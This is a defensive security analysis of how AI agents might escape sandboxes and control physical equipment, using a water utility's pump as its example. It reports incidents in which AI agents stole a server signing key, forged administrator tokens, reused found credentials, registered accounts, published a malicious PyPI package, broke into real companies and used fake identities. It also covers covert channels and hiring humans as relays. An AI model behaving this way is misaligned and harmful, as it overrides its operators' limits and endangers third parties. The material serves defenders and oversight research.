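The agents had also found a way to make credentials without creating accounts. On 13 July they took the key that the package server used to sign administrator tokens, which let them make tokens the server would accept as its own. On 19 July agents running a different internal model found signing material that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the server, and used it to become administrators again. Nobody had replaced the key because OpenAI didn't yet know that anyone had taken it.

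Keeping the signing key in secure hardware, as in Ganesan's design, would have partly solved the problem. Agents that controlled the server on 13 July might still have been able to use the hardware to sign tokens. But they couldn't have left the key behind for others to find six days later, although tokens already signed would have worked until they expired.

An operator can also watch for the creation of new administrators, which is rare on most systems and much easier to judge than an ordinary request. If a new account with permission to control pumps appears on the water company's monitoring website, the website can keep it inactive until a named engineer approves it from another system. If approval took place on the website itself, an agent that was already an administrator there could approve its own new account.

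Recovery also has to cover everything the agent created while it had access. If the reporting agent had briefly been an administrator of the monitoring website, changing the engineers' passwords would leave any new accounts, tokens and signing keys in place. Rebuilding the website from a trusted copy and then reissuing every credential would be safer.

### Opening an account to get further access

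After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other and left the connection open. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed the break-ins.

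The models mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it read credentials from an exposed page, and it stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 also recognized that it was attacking a real company, whose name happened to match the fictional target, but it continued.

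Mythos 5 opened accounts while trying to reach a fictional company whose staff had instructions to install a software package that didn't exist. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and needed an email address to register there. Many email services required a phone number, which it couldn't pay for. It eventually found a free provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened a PyPI account and published the package.

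PyPI's security systems removed the package in about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's database. The PyPI account had given Mythos 5 no rights at the company, but it led to a credential that did. Mythos 5 also opened accounts during the AI Security Institute's evaluation in July.

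The registration checks slowed the model down, according to Anthropic's later assessment. The model decided to publish the package within its first 70 actions but succeeded only after almost 1,400, including hundreds spent trying email providers and looking for a phone number. The delay gave people ample opportunity to intervene, but nobody was watching the run live.

The assessment also corrected the first report. Anthropic's original search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. It withdrew its initial explanation that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic now thinks Mythos 5 was biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated and disregarded strong evidence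 that they were real.

Services can make registration harder by blocking disposable email addresses, limiting how many accounts can come from one source, or delaying a new account's first risky action. PyPI's blocklist held up Mythos 5 for a long time, but the model eventually got through with an address the list didn't cover. Equipment vendors can protect their devices more effectively by giving a new account no control over any device until someone links the two, so an agent that registers with a pump vendor still can't operate any pumps. This fails if the vendor's servers check only that someone is a customer, not which devices are linked to their account, as happened with DJI's message broker.

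The water company can also limit the consequences by restricting its own sandbox to the monitoring website, which keeps the agent away from email providers, software registries and vendors' registration pages. If the agent needs software, an engineer can install it before the run. The package server at OpenAI shows the risk of leaving a route open for software downloads for convenience.

### Buying access

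According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 also tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. These attempts failed. The OpenAI agents found working credentials for free, and OpenAI's technical report describes no purchases.

Mythos 5's one failed attempt is weak evidence that agents can't buy things, because it started with no money and no payment account. A company might give its own agent a card to pay for cloud services, and the agent could use that card to rent a server or buy a phone number without stealing anything. It might also be able to buy a stolen login for a remote-access service if a criminal offered one at a price it could pay.

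Access to money should therefore be controlled in the same way as access to credentials. The water company's reporting agent doesn't need a card, an online wallet or an account with prepaid credit. An agent that does need to buy things should be able to pay only approved suppliers, as in Kodathala's banking test. It should also have a low spending limit, and a person should approve any new supplier.

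Payment limits don't protect a device whose password is already for sale, because somebody else can buy it. The defense is again to replace passwords regularly and require a second factor for remote access.

### How often models use credentials from outside the sandbox

The incidents prove that models will sometimes use credentials nobody gave them, but they don't show how often. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that when models were tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

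This is a large improvement over Mythos 5, but 3.1% would still be too high for an agent that runs often. If the water company's agent faced such a scenario every week, and the weeks were independent, there would be about an 81% chance of at least one violation in a year. The real figure should be much lower, since a well-built sandbox wouldn't present the opportunity every week, but one violation with the wrong credential is enough for the company to lose control of a pump.

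Rates from other tests vary widely with the situation. Anthropic recreated parts of its July incidents and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The simulated cyberattack exercise had no solution inside the permitted area, so these rates reflect behaviour under unusual pressure. Anthropic also reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. The company rated this as low severity.

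An agent seems more likely to look for extra access when it can't complete its task with what it has. The PocketOS agent had run into a credential mismatch. At OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An operator can make this behavior less likely by checking that the agent's account works before a run and by giving the agent an acceptable way to report failure. For example, if the monitoring website is down, the agent should be able to submit a report that says so.

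Instructions help too. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in its products. But the effect of instructions can wear off quickly. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to contact only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% when three of its own turns came afterwards. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A written rule against using other people's credentials is worth including, but it doesn't amount to credential denial.

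### Decoy credentials

Defenders can plant decoy credentials where an agent searching for credentials might find them. A decoy is a fake password or token that no legitimate job uses. If anyone tries it, the system that receives it refuses the login and alerts staff. This alert is usually easier to interpret than unusual timing in network traffic, because there are few innocent reasons to use a decoy.

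OpenAI's technical report lists "deception-based tripwires" among the new detection measures but doesn't describe them or give results. In the attack on the Polish heat and power plant, security software halted a destructive program after it began changing decoy files. The case supports the general idea of using decoys to detect intrusions, but the decoys were files and the attackers were human, so it doesn't show how well a decoy password works against an AI agent.

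The OpenAI agents' behaviour suggests that decoys could have worked against them. They tested the 14 Hugging Face tokens before sharing them, and later tested stolen tokens for the company's messaging system. Testing a token means using it, so a decoy among them would have set off the alarm, possibly before any agent had used a real token. OpenAI could have placed decoys among its own stored secrets, but only Hugging Face could have set up its servers to recognize a fake Hugging Face token.

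At the water company, an engineer could leave a decoy login for the monitoring website in an old configuration file that the reporting agent can read but doesn't need. The login should have no rights, in case a later mistake makes the website accept it. Staff who look after the website should know about the decoy so that they don't try it or delete it as an unexplained account. The company should also check occasionally that a failed login with the decoy still produces an alert.

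A capable model might recognize the decoy and leave it alone, but the decoy's main weakness is that the agent may find a real credential first. A decoy in the next file would not have saved the database at PocketOS if the agent had already picked up the token that could delete it. The decoy also relies on someone acting on the alert. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had an alert and let the run continue.

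## What traffic inspection can see when a command is relayed

If the agent has obtained a credential that can change pump 2's speed, the water company has to recognize the command in transit. The command starts as a web request, becomes an MQTT message, and ends as a number in one of the controller's registers. Each form contains information that the others lack, so what an inspector can detect depends on where the company places it.

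### The same command at four places

The table follows a request for full speed, which the controller in the earlier Modbus example receives as the value 1000 in register 500.

| Place | Visible without decryption | Visible after decryption or in the relay's own logs | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox boundary | The website's address and usually its name; the size and timing of messages | The agent's request to run pump 2 at 100%, and its token | The Modbus command; the state of the plant |
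| Relay: website | The addresses of connected computers; the size and timing of messages | The account used, the pump and the speed | The Modbus command |
| Relay: broker | The same | The topic for pump 2 and the speed, sent by the website | The agent's identity, unless the website adds it |
| Network next to the controller | Everything, because basic Modbus has no encryption: function code 6, register 500, value 1000 | Nothing further | Who asked for the change |

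The industrial command exists only on the last link, because the gateway creates it there. A filter for Modbus writes would therefore find none at the sandbox. In front of the controller, it would detect the write, but the sender would be the gateway, just as it would be if an engineer had requested the write.

The company therefore has to enforce different rules in different places. It can enforce a ban on the agent changing speeds only at the sandbox boundary or the website, where the agent's identity is still known. It can enforce a 60% speed limit wherever the speed is readable, but most effectively next to the controller, where commands from every relay arrive. To trace a command back to the agent, the company could have the website attach a request number that the broker and gateway also record. Without that number, staff would have to match the records by time, and they would be guessing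 if an engineer and the agent both changed speeds in the same minute.

Traffic inspection reveals less with other relays. If the pump took its commands from a vendor's cloud, the company could see a request leave the sandbox and an encrypted message reach the pump, but only the vendor could see what happened in between. With remote desktop software, even decrypted traffic consists of key presses, mouse movements and pictures of a screen. Whether a click opens a valve depends on what is under the pointer, so a filter would also have to interpret the screen.

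### What encryption hides and a proxy restores

*When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) compared what monitoring software could see with and without decryption, using simulated tool calls in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to remote tools. Without decryption, the software saw network addresses, port numbers, the volume and timing of traffic, and the handshake that opens an encrypted connection. The handshake indicated that the connection came from a program rather than a browser. With a decrypting proxy in the path, the software could read each call in full, including terminal commands, database queries and file paths.

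Encrypted connections usually also reveal the site's name, because the client sends it unencrypted during the handshake. *One task to rule them all* (2025) reports that network providers still rely on these names to classify traffic, and that Encrypted Client Hello, a newer feature, undermines this practice by encrypting them. An agent's operator can avoid this problem by making the sandbox request every connection from a proxy by site name.

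A proxy at the sandbox decrypts only the agent's own connections. The website's connection to the broker is encrypted separately. The company owns both ends of that connection and can read the logs there, but it can't do the same with a vendor's device that accepts only the vendor's certificate.

An inspector who can read a request in full may still be unable to tell what it will cause. Suppose the agent is allowed to post its weekly report to the company's chat service, and another program watches the same channel and turns certain messages into pump commands. The agent's message is ordinary text, and the rule that makes it a command is inside the other program. To judge the message, the inspector would need an up-to-date list of every automation connected to the chat service and what each one responds to.

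An unknown address is much easier to deal with, because an allowlist blocks it whatever the message contains. But harmful and harmless messages to the chat service go to the same address, and nearly all of them are harmless. It would be safer to give the agent a tool that posts one report to one channel, and to make sure no automation acts on that channel.

### Recognizing device events in encrypted traffic

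An observer can sometimes identify a command without decrypting it. *PingPong* (Trimananda, Varmarken and colleagues, 2019) studied 19 smart-home devices, including plugs, locks, thermostats and two sprinkler controllers. Its software triggered an event repeatedly, recorded the traffic, and looked for pairs of request and reply packets whose lengths recurred about as often as the event. When one plug switched on, it sent a packet of 556 bytes and received one of 1,293. When it switched off, both packets were one byte longer.

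The software found such signatures for 18 of the 19 devices and detected more than 97% of events on average. An observer listening to the home's Wi-Fi would get about one false match per signature in 40 million packets, and an observer on the internet side of the router got only two in total across about 440 million packets. The sprinklers are the devices most like a pump, and for one of them the software recognized all 100 start and stop commands in the test.

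Trimananda and colleagues also tested relayed commands, controlling devices from a distant phone, through the vendor's cloud, and through IFTTT, an online service that links apps and devices. They compared the traffic between device and cloud for three devices, including a sprinkler, and found that most signatures were the same or very similar however the command was sent. So an observer next to a device may be able to recognize a command without knowing anything about the relay.

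Later work found that accuracy depends heavily on the test. *WiFinger* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 31 events on 10 devices over Wi-Fi, where even the best receiver missed 15–20% of the data packets. Its method accepts a partial match, normally 60% of an event's known packets with the right sizes and spacing. The paper compared this method with two earlier machine-learning systems, first on distinguishing a single event from an idle device and then on continuously tracking all of a device's events.

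| Method | Events found, one event against idle | Events found, continuous monitoring | Alarms that were correct, continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiFinger | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| Peek-a-boo | 96% | 49% | 48% |
| IoTBeholder | 92% | 46% | 35% |

Both older systems do very well in the easy test but are barely usable in the realistic one. WiFinger has limits too. The continuous test left out five events because their traffic was indistinguishable from that of other events. Some camera commands produced no recognizable traffic because the phone only saved a frame from a video it was already receiving.

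The wider field has similar problems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (Baena, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected 531 papers on detecting devices and their activity, and found a gap between this research and systems that people could deploy at home. *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed programs that classify traffic from the raw bytes of packets, and found that most had used old datasets in which some of the supposedly encrypted traffic was readable. Under TLS 1.3, the current standard for encrypting web traffic, an encrypted message itself reveals only its length to a classifier. This is a reason to distrust high accuracy figures for classifiers that supposedly find patterns in encrypted content, but the criticism doesn't apply to PingPong, which relied on lengths.

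### From a home router to an agent's sandbox

These results apply better to the pumping station than to the sandbox. PingPong's observer was at the home, where the device's own traffic passes. An observer at the sandbox sees only the agent's side of the exchange, which resembles the traffic between a phone and the vendor's cloud. PingPong found signatures in that traffic too, but a vendor's app sends nearly the same request each time someone presses a button. An agent may write its own requests, combine several in one connection, or ask for data and a speed change in the same minute. The lengths of its requests would probably vary much more than an app's, though none of these studies tested this.

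At the station, the company could record the encrypted messages that reach the gateway while an engineer changes the speed, and build a signature from their lengths. The signature might show that a speed command had arrived, but it would not reliably show which speed, since "55" and "60" have the same number of characters and "100" has only one more. A length signature is therefore a poor substitute for the broker's records, and makes sense mainly for equipment whose traffic the company can't decrypt.

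Work on agents' own traffic has produced much coarser categories. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined encrypted traffic between users and agents. Its classifier identified which of five kinds of activity was under way with 94.1% accuracy, and which of 50 agents was in use with 86.7%. Telling a request for pump data from a request for pump speed requires much finer distinctions than telling web search from image generation. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites this and similar studies and concludes that an observer can "in principle" learn agents' behaviour from the network.

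An agent's operator can label its training data correctly, which is one advantage it has over the eavesdroppers in these studies. *SoK: How Are Flows Labeled?* (2026) points out that identifying which program produced a connection requires software on the machine itself, and the operator can install that software because it controls the sandbox. But an operator that can record what the agent asked for has less need to infer it from packet lengths.

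### A thousand false alarms for ten commands

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare. Suppose a large organization's network makes 10 million connections a day, and 10 of them contain a command that an agent is sending to a machine through a relay. A detector that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and about 10 correct ones.

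- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 a day.
- False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.0001, or about 1,000 a day.
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000), or about 1%.

If each alarm took five minutes to check, staff would spend 83 hours a day checking alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. Sohail also makes the general point that small error rates can make a detector useless on a busy network. Frequent false alarms also make staff more likely to misjudge an alert, and OpenAI's staff let a run continue after a correct one.

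A short destination allowlist helps by removing most of the connections. If the sandbox may contact only the monitoring website and connects to it 2,000 times a day, the detector has to examine only those 2,000 connections.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, 10 commands a day | 9.9 a day | 1,000 a day | 1% |
| Allowlist, 10 commands a day | 9.9 a day | 0.2 a day | 98% |
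| Allowlist, 10 commands a day, but 1% of harmless connections flagged | 9.9 a day | 20 a day | 33% |
| Allowlist, one command a year | 0.99 a year | 73 a year | 1.3% |

The third row matters because the detector may make more mistakes on the remaining connections than on the network as a whole. These connections are the hardest to judge because they all go to the website that also accepts speed changes. The last row is probably closest to what a careful company would face. Nearly all its alarms would still be false, but with only one or two a week, somebody could check each of them properly.

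Exact matching produces far fewer false alarms. At PingPong's false-match rate on the internet side of the router, 10 million connections of 40 packets each would produce about two false matches a day, but the method only detects devices whose signatures the observer already has. The calculation in the table applies mainly where the company can't block commands with a fixed rule, because it can't decrypt the traffic or doesn't know what effect a message will have.

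### Lampson's confinement problem

Inspection has a theoretical limit that better detectors don't remove. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Even if the program can't access files or send messages, its owner must still receive a bill, and the amount can carry information about the data. Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel and distinguishes it from covert channels, which nobody intended for communication.

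Lampson considers several rules that would confine the program:

- Under total isolation, the program may not call any other program. This would be sufficient, but Lampson considers it impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak something.
- Under transitivity, if the program calls another one that the customer doesn't trust, that one must be confined too.
- Under masking, the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer could work out the bill from published prices, for example, and the service could only accept or reject it.

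Transitivity applies well to the water company's relays. It requires the monitoring website either to be trustworthy enough to reject the agent's speed commands or to have no power to pass them on. Masking only partly suits the weekly report. The company can set the report's format and recalculate its totals, but it can't specify in advance the explanation of why pump 2 used more electricity than usual, because it needs the agent to work that out.

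Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and suggested the easier alternative of limiting how much information the channels can carry. The company can shorten the report, restrict its format and send it once a week. But as long as the report has to contain something its readers don't already know, the company can seldom prove that it contains no other information.

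This is a more serious problem for keeping secrets than for operating machines. A leak needs only a recipient who understands the message, but changing a pump's speed also requires something with access to the pump to turn the message into a command. If every relay ignores the text of the report, nothing in that text can change the pump's speed.

### Opening a valve and steering a robot

A very narrow channel may be too slow to control a machine, even if nobody can prove that it carries nothing, but that depends on how much the agent has to send. Lampson accepts that a covert channel's data rate may be very low. Noise alone doesn't close a channel, since error-correcting codes can get a message through reliably at a lower rate.

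A command to open a valve can be a single bit, or one yes-or-no choice, if the relay is already set up to open that particular valve on a signal. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, explain why capacity, the usual measure of a channel, misses signals this short. Capacity is the average rate at which a channel can carry information over a very long time. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third four, and so on, so sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units. The average rate, *n* ÷ (2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero as *n* grows, so the channel has zero capacity even though it delivers four bits without error in 15 units.

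If one unit is a second, this zero-capacity channel could take one second to deliver the order to open a valve, or 15 seconds to pick one of 16 valves. A 20-bit message would take 12 days. Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion", which also considers the length of the sensitive message and how accurately it arrives.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents. An agent that can reason about its recipient may choose to leak the most damaging bits, which an ordinary program has no reason to do, so limiting how much the agent can leak does not necessarily limit the harm. The paper is about confidential data, so applying this to a valve is an inference, and it depends on the signal meaning the same thing to the agent and the relay. The paper also advises designing systems so that the worst outcome is tolerable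 even if some communication gets through, and that advice applies here too.

The defender's reply is convincing, however, when an agent has to steer a machine continuously. Suppose an agent had to correct the six joints of a robot arm 20 times a second, with 16 bits for each joint. It would have to send 1,920 bits for every second of movement. Over a channel limited to one bit a second, that would take 32 minutes, which is far too slow to control the arm. The agent would also need a fast return path for the sensor readings.

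Constant control also gives an observer a sequence of commands to recognize, which a single order to open a valve does not. *Can You Still See Me?* (2022) identified control commands as the useful part of the traffic for recognizing a remotely operated robot's movements, because they affect the traffic's timing and content. *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (Tang, Barradas and colleagues, 2023) recorded encrypted traffic between a robot arm and its controlling computer while the arm did one of four tasks, such as pouring water or pressing a key. A classifier identified the right task 97% of the time. However, the study used only those four tasks and 200 recordings, and it captured traffic on the robot's own link, so the result is weak evidence of what an observer at a sandbox could recognize.

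The same robot can make some complicated movements without constant control. Tang and colleagues used scripts of high-level commands, such as moving the arm in a straight line or closing the gripper, and each task took between 5 and 30 seconds. The arm also has a low-level mode, in which the controlling computer adjusts individual joints and reacts to sensor readings. When the machine does more of this work itself, an agent has to send less, so a slow channel protects the machine less.

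Pump 2 is much more like the valve than like the robot arm in low-level mode, because its controller holds the speed steady and the agent has to send a new number only when it wants a different speed. Even to manage the water level in a tank, the agent might need to send only one correction every ten minutes, and a channel of one bit a second could carry 600 bits in that time. Restricting the size of the agent's messages would therefore do little to stop it from controlling the pump. If the gateway limited how often the pump's speed may change, that would restrict the agent far more, whichever relay it used.

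## People who pass the command on

When an engineer enters a speed for pump 2 that the agent's weekly report recommended, a limit on how often the speed may change still applies. Most of the other barriers don't stop the command, because the engineer's credential is valid and the command looks like the engineer's other speed changes. If the report gave a false reason for the change, the only trace at the sandbox is a sentence in a report the agent was assigned to write.

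Taken literally, credential denial forbids this, since the agent has in effect used the engineer's account. But the website can't enforce the rule, because it can't detect why an engineer typed a number.

### Four kinds of human relay

People who pass on a command differ in what they know and what access they have. A willing insider knows the request is improper and carries it out anyway, often for money. A deceived employee would refuse if they knew the facts. A contractor may have been told nothing false and treats the request as routine work. A stranger hired for one task has no account with the company and may not know whose machine it is.

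| Person | Credential denial | Traffic inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Willing insider | Doesn't help, because the insider's own login is valid | May find messages or payments that arrange the deal, if they leave the sandbox; the command looks like normal work |
| Deceived employee | Doesn't help, for the same reason | Sees the false claim, but has to check it against plant data to know that it is false |
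| Contractor | Can restrict remote access to booked jobs and particular machines | Sees an ordinary work request, and later a remote session that stands out only if nobody booked it |
| Stranger hired for one task | Gives the stranger no login, but doesn't lock the pump house | Sees a connection to a hiring service, which an allowlist would block; sees nothing if the stranger presses a button by hand |

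Limiting credentials is most useful against the contractor's mistake. If the contractor's remote access works only for pump 4 on Tuesday morning, the contractor can't use it to carry out a plausible request to adjust pump 2. An engineer who runs all the pumps needs broader access, so the company has to protect that engineer from false information. An agent may supply false information without anyone telling it to, as Mythos 5 did when it used fake identities on a software maintainer.

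### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

The best-documented insider cases involve only humans and concern data and office computers, so any lessons about AI agents or physical equipment such as pumps are inferences.

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support workers abroad to copy customers' data from its support systems. The criminals used the data to impersonate the company and trick customers into handing over cryptocurrency. Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) says no passwords, private keys or funds were exposed.

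Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, describes a lawsuit against TaskUs, the outsourcing firm that employed the workers. One worker in Indore, India, allegedly used her phone to photograph customer records on her screen, up to 200 in a day, for $200 a picture. More than 69,000 customers were affected. According to the lawsuit, the thefts began in September 2024, though Coinbase had dated the breach to late December.

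The company could not have stopped the worker by withholding credentials, because the job required a login. Inspecting the content of traffic would have shown only a support worker opening customer records, since the photographs never crossed the company's network. The number of records was a better clue, because a support worker probably doesn't need to open 200 accounts in one day.

Accounts differ on who noticed the breach. Cybersecurity Help's *Coinbase data breach linked to bribed Indian support staff at TaskUs* says it was discovered in January 2025, when someone caught a TaskUs employee photographing her screen. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* says the company found it by monitoring who opened customer information. Both may be true if one discovery led to the other. Coinbase then ended its relationship with TaskUs and tightened its controls on vendors and insiders. TaskUs dismissed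 the two employees it had identified and closed a support unit of 226 people, according to Today's General Counsel's *Coinbase Data Breach Leads to Support Agent's Arrest in India*.

The lawsuit also claims that team leaders and operations managers took part. TaskUs disputes this and says it found only two employees who stole data. If the claim is true, any rule that requires a supervisor's approval would be much weaker protection, because supervisors were involved in the scheme.

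### Laptop farms

US prosecutors have described helpers who lent their names or homes rather than their access at work. North Korean IT workers used stolen or borrowed American identities to get remote jobs. The employers sent laptops to US homes, which investigators call laptop farms, where a resident kept them running so the workers could control them from abroad.

One group placed workers at more than 100 companies between about 2021 and October 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Its six American helpers received nearly $700,000 between them, and some of them attached remote-control hardware to the laptops. Others worked for much less:

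- Two men in California received at least $3,450 and $4,500, and a soldier in Georgia at least $51,397, according to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*.
- A man in Nashville received $15,100 for hosting laptops for about a year, and a man in New York received $89,000. Their cases are in the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.
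- A woman named Chapman charged the workers $176,850, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The employers had issued the credentials themselves to people they believed they had hired. The three men's scheme got past video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The connections then came from American homes, where the employers expected their staff to be. The FBI ended the Nashville operation by searching the man's home in August 2023, and searched eight locations connected with the larger group in October 2024.

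These cases weaken the argument for requiring physical presence. A security key or a button on the equipment doesn't keep out an agent with a helper in the room, and some of these helpers cost only a few thousand dollars. The company can make this harder by issuing security keys in person and checking that whoever collects a key is the person who does the work.

### AI agents that hire people

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents could commit physical crimes by hiring people through online labour platforms, because a hired person can drive, carry things and meet others. RentAHuman, a platform built for AI agents to hire people, launched in February 2026. An agent can search for workers, post a job and arrange payment through its software interface.

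RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but the paid work people have done is modest. Pérez Colomé's *Hire a human* (2026) describes two completed jobs. One person earned $70 for holding up a sign in Budapest for two hours, and another earned €9 for walking in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. A human artist had posted the first job, and nobody explained the purpose of the second. Four registered workers told El País that no AI had given them a job, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*. One of them had a balance of $3 and said he had never been paid for some of his work. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

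It is hard to tell how many of the employers are AI agents. A researcher whom Pérez Colomé interviewed found that 87% of 779 listings were labelled "human", but users or the platform set these labels and nobody can verify them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) give a good reason to distrust them in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. Of the 303 listings they collected in February, 99 had reached the site through software interfaces, and the site labelled all 99 as human. People using the interfaces may have posted some of these, but a worker had no reliable way to tell.

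The median offer was $25 per worker. An account named Clawdia posted a job to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another system posted seven jobs to phone a public library and send the answers to a web address where a program would collect them. An account called Cursor Agent posted software and design tasks, apparently from inside a code editor and perhaps without the developer's knowledge. Few requests led to a hire. The paper's counts conflict, but they put the share of filled places between 0.8% and 2.4%. Deshkumar or Mehta also tried a job that required following an Instagram page, and was neither accepted nor paid.

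None of these jobs involved operating industrial equipment. The closest is an AI-managed laundromat, which RentAHuman lists among its own trial projects. The evidence so far shows that an agent can advertise cheaply for a human relay and that listings draw a median of 29 applications, but not that an agent has found someone willing to operate industrial equipment.

The site could refuse some jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, based on signs such as requests to create accounts or to move the conversation elsewhere. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and only one of those was harmless. But they wrote the rules after studying the same listings, so the error rate on new ones would probably be higher. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a deeper problem, that several harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful job. For example, a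 request to photograph a control panel and a later request to press a button would each look innocent, especially if different workers took them.

A person hired through a website is the easiest human relay for the water company to block at the sandbox, because the reporting agent has no reason to contact hiring sites and its allowlist already excludes all of them. An agent with open internet access and a way to pay could hire someone. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* reports that RentAHuman's terms make the client responsible for what its agent does. This determines who is liable for damage but doesn't prevent it.

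### How often people do what an AI asks

In an experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 volunteers texted for seven days with two partners they had never met. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The human partners had six hours of training and followed the same general plan for building trust as the AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%.

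With 22 volunteers, that is about ten people compared with four. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, which may explain some of the gap. Ten other volunteers dropped out before the end. The human partners were university staff, and the paper acknowledges that practised scammers might do better. Much stronger models have also appeared since. So the experiment is weak evidence that AI is more persuasive than people, but good evidence that an AI posing as a friend can get a substantial share of people to do something small.

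Both models had safeguards meant to make them admit to being an AI, but a single instruction to keep up a human-like conversation overrode those safeguards. The water company should therefore not rely on the agent to identify itself to staff. The company's mail system can label every message from the sandbox.

Research on robots has looked at people who know they are dealing with a machine. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews this work and finds mixed results. In one study, people obeyed a robot security guard more often when it seemed human-like, but several others found that a human-like appearance made no significant difference. Another study found that people protested more when a robot gave them a tedious task than when a person did. The requests in this research are usually harmless. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), for example,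 a robot asks people to fill in a voluntary 300-question questionnaire.

An engineer who gets a recommendation from the company's own reporting agent knows it is an AI but, unlike all these volunteers, also knows that the company chose it and that its earlier reports were right. That could easily make the engineer more compliant than a stranger would be, but none of these experiments measured this effect. The company could test for it by occasionally putting a deliberately wrong recommendation in a report and counting how many engineers notice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes similar experiments with planted errors and also raises the question of how supervision changes when people are tired or have several agents to watch.

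### A second person and a second channel

The simplest protection against one mistaken or dishonest person is two-person approval. The monitoring website would hold any request for a speed above 60% until a second engineer approved it from a separate account. The rule should cover only dangerous changes, to avoid approval fatigue.

The second engineer adds little protection if both people rely on the same report, because one false sentence can mislead them both. The approval page should show the requested speed next to the tank level and valve positions read directly from the plant. It should leave out the agent's explanation, at least until the second engineer has looked at the readings.

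Confirming a request through a separate channel guards against false identities. Suppose a contractor gets an email, apparently from the control room, asking for a change to pump 2. The contractor calls the control room and asks whether anyone there sent it. The contractor has to place the call, using the number in the service contract and not one from the email, because whoever wrote a false email could also supply a false number.

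A video call is a poor way to confirm someone's identity. Insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* described scam operations that routinely used software to change a caller's face during short "verification" calls. The laptop-farm schemes also got past video interviews. Calling a known telephone number, or getting approval on the other person's registered device as in Ganesan's design, is more reliable.

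### Dividing the work and recording it

Separation of duties means that no one person holds powers that would be dangerous together. At the water company, the person who creates accounts should not be able to approve speed changes, or they could create an account for a second engineer who doesn't exist and use it to approve a change. The company could also have the agent's reports read by someone who can't change pump speeds. That person would have to explain any recommendation to a colleague who can, and the colleague could ask questions before acting on it.

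A company can record contractors' remote sessions so that it can later see who changed which setting. The remote-access gateway saves what appeared on the screen and what the contractor typed. The recording usually doesn't show who requested the change, because the request may have arrived by phone or email. Requiring a job number for every session lets the company trace the work back to the original request. If that request came from the agent, the company can find it in the sandbox's records.

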